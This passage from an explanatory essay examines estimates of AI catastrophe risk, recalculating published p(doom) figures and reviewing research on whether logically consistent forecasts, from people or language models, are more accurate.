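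The true remainder may be smaller. The 38% has no deadline for the catastrophe, while the 31% only covers the period to 2100, so some of the seven points could be takeovers after that. Both figures are also group aggregates, so any breakdown is approximate.

The group published no unconditional figure for AI catastrophe, but its answers imply a range for the part of the risk that comes from AGI arriving by 2070. It gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, so the chance by 2070 must lie between the two. Multiplying each by the 38% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 gives a range of about 12% (0.32 × 0.38) to 28% (0.73 × 0.38).

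The 73% for AGI also differs from the 81% for transformative AI, although the definitions are similar. This could be because the 81% assumes no earlier catastrophe. If 73% is the overall chance, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent AGI is 0.73 / 0.81 = 90%. A 10% risk of such a catastrophe is high but not absurd, and the figures for the five members imply the same risk.

Samotsvety's members said more about why forecasters differed than about why answers varied between questions. In the discussion under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland attributed the wide ranges to differences in intuition that are very hard to resolve, and said a narrow range would have made him suspect that members were copying one another. He put takeover at 35% but thought further reflection could move his estimate anywhere from 10% to 90%. The members had no time to write up their reasons,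 so readers can't tell which catastrophes they had in mind for the remainder.

A reader asked why Samotsvety's 25% was ten times the figure on Metaculus. Lifland said he gave Metaculus little weight because probably fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He ranked Samotsvety above superforecasters in general, but admitted he was biased.

### From 42.22% to 17.42%

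The blogger Liam Robins also had to judge whom to trust. Robins's 2025 essay estimated a 30.63% chance of doom from a list of 11 claims, each of which would be a reason to reject the case for doom. The list came from Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the 2025 figure as 37.5%. The difference matches a single change, from 50% to 25%, in the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe.

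Robins found the 37.5% far too high and cut it to 3.38% by multiplying it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too. Their product is 0.09. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds, however, and Robins multiplied the probability. Applying the same factors to the odds turns 37.5% into 5.1%. As one commenter noticed, Robins's method would bring even someone certain of doom down to 9%. The commenter also suspected that Robins would have picked other factors if the analysis had come out differently. Robins had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before starting, and acknowledged that landing in the middle of that range was a warning sign of confirmation bias.

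In August 2026 Robins updated the probabilities for the claims. These steps reproduce the new total:

| Step | Calculation | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives soon and AI goes far beyond human intelligence | 0.95 × 0.99 | 94.1% |
| It lacks moral goodness, tries to conquer, can't be aligned and can do physical harm | 94.1% × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.99 | 47.5% |
| People fail to stop it and it doesn't spare them | 47.5% × 0.70 × 0.99 | 32.9% |
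| Superintelligence arrives without that threat, but peace doesn't follow | (94.1% − 47.5%) × 0.20 | 9.3% |
| **Doom** | 32.9% + 9.3% | **42.2%** |

More than a fifth of the total comes from futures in which AI is aligned or harmless and things still go badly. Treating all the claims as one chain would give under 7%, because the chain would require AI to be misaligned and also require peace to fail after alignment succeeds.

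Robins then dropped two of the three adjustments. Developers and officials had begun to warn about the risk, and the failure of past doomsday predictions is weak evidence, since nobody would be around to record a correct one. For the superforecasters, Robins took their median from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, a 0.88% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gave it a weight of 60%:

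0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 0.53% + 16.89% = 17.42%

The new weighting explains nearly all of the 14-point rise from 3.38%. Applying last year's factors to 42.22% would give 3.8%, and applying the new weighting to last year's 37.5% would give 15.5%. The updated claims therefore account for between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the rise, depending on which change is applied first.

A weighted average of the two figures is justified if Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' view is right and a 40% chance that the eleven-claim model is. If each side instead holds part of the evidence, there is a better case for weighting the odds. Robins mentions this alternative and calls the 60% largely arbitrary. Superforecasters have the best record on short-term questions, which favors giving them more weight. But that record may not carry over to one-off events decades away, and they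 had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the mathematics olympiad gold that it won in July 2025.

The choices matter a great deal:

| Change to the weighting | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Superforecasters' figure for 2100 (2.4%) | 18.3% |
| 80% weight on superforecasters | 9.1% |
| Same weights, applied to the odds | 4.9% |
| Samotsvety's 25% in place of the superforecasters' 0.88% | 31.9% |

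The two inputs should also describe the same event. Robins counts futures without peace as doom, and these needn't kill a tenth of humanity, so the superforecasters might give a higher figure for doom defined this way. The date hardly matters, because their figure contributes little to the total.

Robins has no set of component probabilities that produces the 17.42%. The eleven claims still imply 42.22%, and the superforecasters gave no probabilities for them. If the chance of superintelligence stays at 94%, the risk once it arrives must fall from 45% to 18.5%, but the essay doesn't establish whether that drop comes from a better chance of people stopping a rogue AI or from easier alignment. The 17.42% is usable as a headline, but nobody could update it claim by claim as news comes in.

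### A tree that can hold two answers

A team at AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, built an online tool for breaking down a headline estimate. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains how it works. Users choose an event and a time limit, then set the probability of each branch and the probability of the event within it. The tree has four splits:

- AI makes the event more likely, or it doesn't.
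- If it does, most of the danger comes from a single AI, or from several.
- If from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger, or it has none.
- If it has one, it expects the event to happen, or it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI raises the risk of catastrophe. If it does, they see a 60% chance that the danger comes mainly from a single AI and a 40% chance that it comes from several. They put the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a single dangerous AI, 10% with several and 2% if AI doesn't add to the danger. Their headline figure is the weighted average, 0.70 × (0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 10%) + 0.30 × 2% = 16%.

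If the user's gut estimate of the total is 10%, the tool offers two ways to respond. Its sensitivity analysis calculates how far the total moves when one figure changes. In this example, each percentage point cut from the single-AI risk lowers the total by 0.42 points, so cutting that risk from 30% to about 16% would bring the total to 10%. The user can also fix the total at 10%, which overrides the branches without deleting them, and switch between the fixed and calculated totals with a click. The tool lets people label a tree as their "inside view" or "outside view", as Robins did in prose, but Herrington describes no way to weight the two views.

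The project describes the nodes of the tree as both "independent" and "mutually exclusive", but two branches that each have some chance of being true can't be both. The team clearly means mutually exclusive, because it explains that raising one branch has to lower the other, and the tool's arithmetic follows that rule. Anyone who treated the branches as independent in their own calculation would get too low a total, as happened with Ruth's fast and slow takeoffs.

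Users of the tool can also enter a range for each figure, and one setting draws a random value from each range separately to produce a range for the total. This assumes independence in a different sense, that the user's doubts about the figures are unrelated. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is should expect the risks in several branches to be high together or low together, so separate draws would make the final range too narrow.

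The tree needs no "other" category because each split divides futures into those that fit a description and those that don't. Even an unlisted scenario belongs on some branch, though users may not think of it when they fill that branch in. For example, while building the tree, the team came to consider it much more likely that a powerful, otherwise aligned AI would cause a catastrophe by mistake, a scenario it had paid little attention to before.

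One reader objected that the tree has no split for a slow or fast takeoff. The total can still be right without one, but users have to average over takeoff speeds in their heads. Two people who enter the same 30% for a single dangerous AI may disagree about how much that figure depends on takeoff speed, and the tool's comparison of their trees would not show it.

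## Does a consistent estimate deserve more trust?

An inconsistent set of estimates contains at least one wrong figure, which is a good reason to trust the set less. Consistency justifies only slightly more trust. On questions with known answers, consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, and repairing inconsistent forecasts usually improves them. But those results depend on at least some forecasters knowing something about the answer, and it isn't clear that anyone does about AI catastrophe.

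### Moving to the nearest consistent figures

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% overall and extinction from one type of AI accident at 10%. Raising the first figure to 10% would make them consistent, and so would cutting the second to 5%. The standard mathematical repair instead looks for the consistent pair that is closest to the original one, measured by the sum of the squared changes. If x is the new headline and y the new accident figure, both in percent, the task is to

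minimize (x − 5)² + (y − 10)², where y ≤ x

The answer is 7.5% for both. Each figure moves by 2.5 points, so the squared changes add up to 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, whereas moving only one figure by five points would give 25. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a philosophy blog post, credits the method to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi and calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation".

The nearest pair also has a useful guarantee. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, prove that this repair never worsens a forecaster's total Brier score, whatever happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. These are the totals for the two forecasts:

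| What happens | Score for 5% and 10% | Score for 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't cause extinction | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| The accident causes extinction | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |
| AI causes extinction in another way | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |

The guarantee holds because every possible outcome is itself a consistent set of figures, with 100% for whatever happened and 0% for everything else. If each set of figures is treated as a point, the consistent ones form a region with no dents or holes. Moving an inconsistent set to the nearest point in that region brings it closer to every point in the region, including the one for the actual outcome.

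Other repairs can improve or worsen the total score, depending on what happens. Raising the headline estimate to 10% worsens the score to 0.02 if there is no extinction, and cutting the accident estimate to 5% worsens it to 1.805 if the accident happens.

The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error in each figure. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The repair changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both figures improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first figure was right and the repair makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Someone who cares only about the headline figure therefore cannot be sure the repair will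 help.

Conditional probabilities are harder to repair because the rules multiply them. As Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, the guarantee applies to rules that only add or subtract probabilities. Ruth gave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and a 40% risk of catastrophe if one happens. Together these imply a 12% chance of a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe, which conflicts with her 10% headline. She could avoid the multiplication by replacing the 40% with the 12%. The nearest consistent figures are then 11% for a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe and 11% for the headline. Like the smallest repairs discussed earlier, this leaves no risk in futures without a fast takeoff, so the closest consistent numbers can still be implausible.

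### Tests on human forecasters

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five groups. Each person gave probabilities for ten simple events and 24 combinations, such as one event happening without another. The table gives the average Brier score before and after the researchers made each person's forecasts consistent:

| Forecasters and subject | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 12% |
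| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 9% |
| 29 basketball fans, one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 14% |
| 36 basketball fans, another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 9% |
| 17 Houston homeowners, house prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 19% |

The mathematics guarantees that these scores can't get worse, so only the size of the gain is informative. A second measure, which can get worse, is the average probability a person gave to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. It also improved in all five groups, which is better evidence that the repair uses real information.

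Some of the forecasts were still poor after the repair. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and the share-price and Houston groups did worse than that both before and after the repair.

Predd and colleagues also repaired each group's forecasts together to produce one consistent set per group. That set's Brier score was 3% to 14% better than that of a plain average. The team's 2008 paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presents a method of this kind that lets experts skip questions. It reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods.

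Inconsistency can also suggest that a forecaster is less reliable. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked people extra, logically related questions, adjusted their answers to make them consistent, and gave less weight to people whose original answers had been inconsistent. In two studies, this improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

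Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from a study in which 58 psychology students answered questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In the best case, giving more weight to students whose answers were more consistent cut the average error by 21.4%.

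The gain was larger when the related questions were far apart. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong gives consistent answers without trying, but someone who is guessing has to remember their earlier guesses. When the four questions are asked together, a guesser can easily make the numbers fit. So consistency suggests knowledge mainly when it would be hard to achieve by guessing. Even then it can mislead, because people who are certain of a wrong answer are also consistent.

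Published breakdowns of AI risk resemble the easy version of this test because the forecaster sees all the figures together and often calculates the total from the parts. A forecaster's consistency on other topics isn't much help either. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their consistency on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved only slightly, and hardly at all when the related questions were asked together.

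The link between consistency and accuracy is stronger in tasks where the right answer follows from the information provided. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people estimated the share of two turtle species on a fictional island from genetic data. Bayes' theorem gives the exact answer, so obeying the rules of probability is part of getting it right.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), intelligence analysts judged the probability of competing hypotheses from given evidence. Collins and colleagues count it among the studies in which repairing inconsistencies in people's judgements made those judgements more accurate. Analysts who estimate AI risk have no comparable set of agreed inputs.

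Older research found no reliable link between consistency and accuracy, though Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small to detect one. They also point out that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical consistency.

### Why the results may not carry over

All these tests used questions whose answers researchers could check. Some people know more than others about basketball or house prices, and the repair and weighting methods make use of that. If nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, giving more weight to consistent forecasters could simply favour those who are better at arithmetic.

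AI risk also lacks the kind of model that makes calculation reliable in other fields. Engineers can break a nuclear accident into component failures because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition doesn't hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended environments. A set of scenario estimates can therefore be consistent even if it leaves out an important one.

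### Tests on language models

AI forecasters make such tests much cheaper. A researcher can ask a language model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Paleka and colleagues compared how badly models broke each of their ten rules with how inaccurate their forecasts were. A correlation of 1 in the table below would mean that inaccuracy rose exactly in line with inconsistency, and a negative one means that the more consistent models did worse:

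| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The chain rule was the best guide to accuracy, while the law of total probability, which underlies most checks on headline estimates, was one of the weakest. But the individual figures are unstable. Scoring the same violations differently raised the 0.20 to 0.77. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't mean one causes the other. The models they tested date from 2024 and are now well behind the best.

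A newer test found a closer link between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various ranges of future stock returns. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than consistency. The most consistent model was about 100 times as consistent as the least, while the best Brier score, 0.197, was only 9% lower than the worst, 0.216. In an extreme example from the paper, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

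Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and used those answers to adjust its original forecast. This made it more consistent on the rules it was built to follow, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee covers the combined score on all the related questions, and the forecaster kept only its answer to the original one.

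Yuan and colleagues tried several repairs on forecasts from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with access to web search. The questions covered subjects such as sport, economics and elections:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent figures | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an AI model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
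| Train a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the methods removed every inconsistency, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than either of these methods, but left more than half of the partition violations in place.

The most accurate method used the forecaster's reasons. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasons from the trained model's input, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Comparing the numbers is enough to detect that two forecasts conflict, but the reasons help to identify which one is wrong. A human forecaster with conflicting figures can likewise learn more by comparing the arguments for each than by averaging them.

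Consistency may also result from accuracy rather than produce it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a model only on whether its forecasts came true, and the model then broke fewer consistency rules. This training isn't possible for forecasts of human extinction, because there are no outcomes to learn from.

### The objection that the numbers are worthless

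Some critics think there is little point in checking these estimates. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A trustworthy probability usually comes from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and AI extinction has neither, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. In a passage quoted by Shendruk, they write that forecasters aren't "drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk contrasts these forecasts with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and centuries of data, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of safety records.

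The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) points out that this doesn't work well when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Even an accurate number might not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been exactly right, but the company's planners hadn't thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct p(doom) still wouldn't know which dangers to prepare for. Scenario estimates would be more useful, if anyone could make them reliable.

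A consistency check uses only the stated numbers and the logical relations between the events, so it can be done now, without the past catastrophes or theory of AI that these critics find missing. An auditor can likewise see that a column of expenses doesn't match the stated total without knowing what the company spent. If the estimates really are hunches, this is one of the few ways to test them.

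This reply justifies the consistency check but not the estimates. If the forecaster who gave 5% and 10% changes both figures to 7.5%, the figures become consistent but are still hunches, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies just as strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. By the same reasoning, those policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

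The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock is involved in, could supply some of the missing evidence. It uses AI systems to forecast disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. The smaller disasters can be observed, and Harford thinks they might be informative about the larger risks.

According to Harford, these forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. The estimates are consistent and leave at least 3.5 percentage points for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. A good record of forecasting smaller disasters would be a better reason to trust the AI estimate than its consistency with the overall one.

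The critics could still answer that two hunches may contradict each other only because the person holds them loosely. To meet this objection, a consistency check has to allow for imprecision.

### When each figure is a range

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 5–15%, that a forecaster gives when no single number seems justified. Ranges conflict only if it is impossible to pick one number from each and get a consistent set. As in the earlier check for rounding, a critic tests whether the lowest value the ranges allow for a branch exceeds the highest they allow for the headline.

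Ruth's contradiction disappears under this test. Suppose she replaces her 10% headline with 5–15%, her 30% chance of a fast takeoff with 20–40%, and her 40% risk given a fast takeoff with 30–50%. The lowest value for the fast branch is now 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which is below the 15% at the top of her headline range. She could settle on a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, a 35% risk given one, and a 12% headline. The fast branch would then contribute 8.75 percentage points, and the remaining 3.25 would imply a plausible risk of about 4% in futures without a fast takeoff.

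The check still narrows the range of her headline estimate to 6–15%, ruling out 5%, because the fast branch is at least 6%. The range would narrow further if her estimates depended on each other. If she would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% only when she put its risk at 50%, she couldn't combine the two lowest values. If one estimate also rose by a point whenever the other fell by a point, the fast branch, and therefore her headline, would be at least 10%.

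Farah, another invented forecaster, puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1–1%. She also sees a 20–40% chance that an AI system escapes human control by then, and a 10–30% chance of extinction by 2100 if one does. Even the lowest values of those two ranges give 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, twice the top of her first range. Imprecision can't explain the conflict, because no values within her ranges are consistent. She has to raise the first range or lower at least one of the other two.

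A probability range can be read as a pair of betting prices. Someone who puts extinction at 5–15% would buy a ticket that pays $100 if extinction happens for up to $5, sell one for $15 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. A bettor can guarantee a profit against this forecaster only if the forecaster's ranges conflict, as Farah's do.

Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. This equals the smallest margin that removes the conflict when applied to every figure, so it also shows how much imprecision would excuse a contradiction. For the forecaster with 5% and 10%, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, since 5% plus 2.5 and 10% minus 2.5 are both 7.5%. For Ruth's original figures, it is about 1.2 points, because a 28.8% chance of a fast takeoff and a 38.8% risk if it happens imply a headline of at least about 11.2%.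 A forecaster who works to "0.5 significant figures", as Christiano does, can easily claim a margin that wide.

Wide ranges make consistency easy. A forecaster who answers 0–100% to every question will never contradict themselves, but provides no information. It therefore helps to ask for ranges before checking whether the estimates are consistent. If a forecaster widens the ranges only after a conflict appears, the original figures were more precise than the beliefs behind them.
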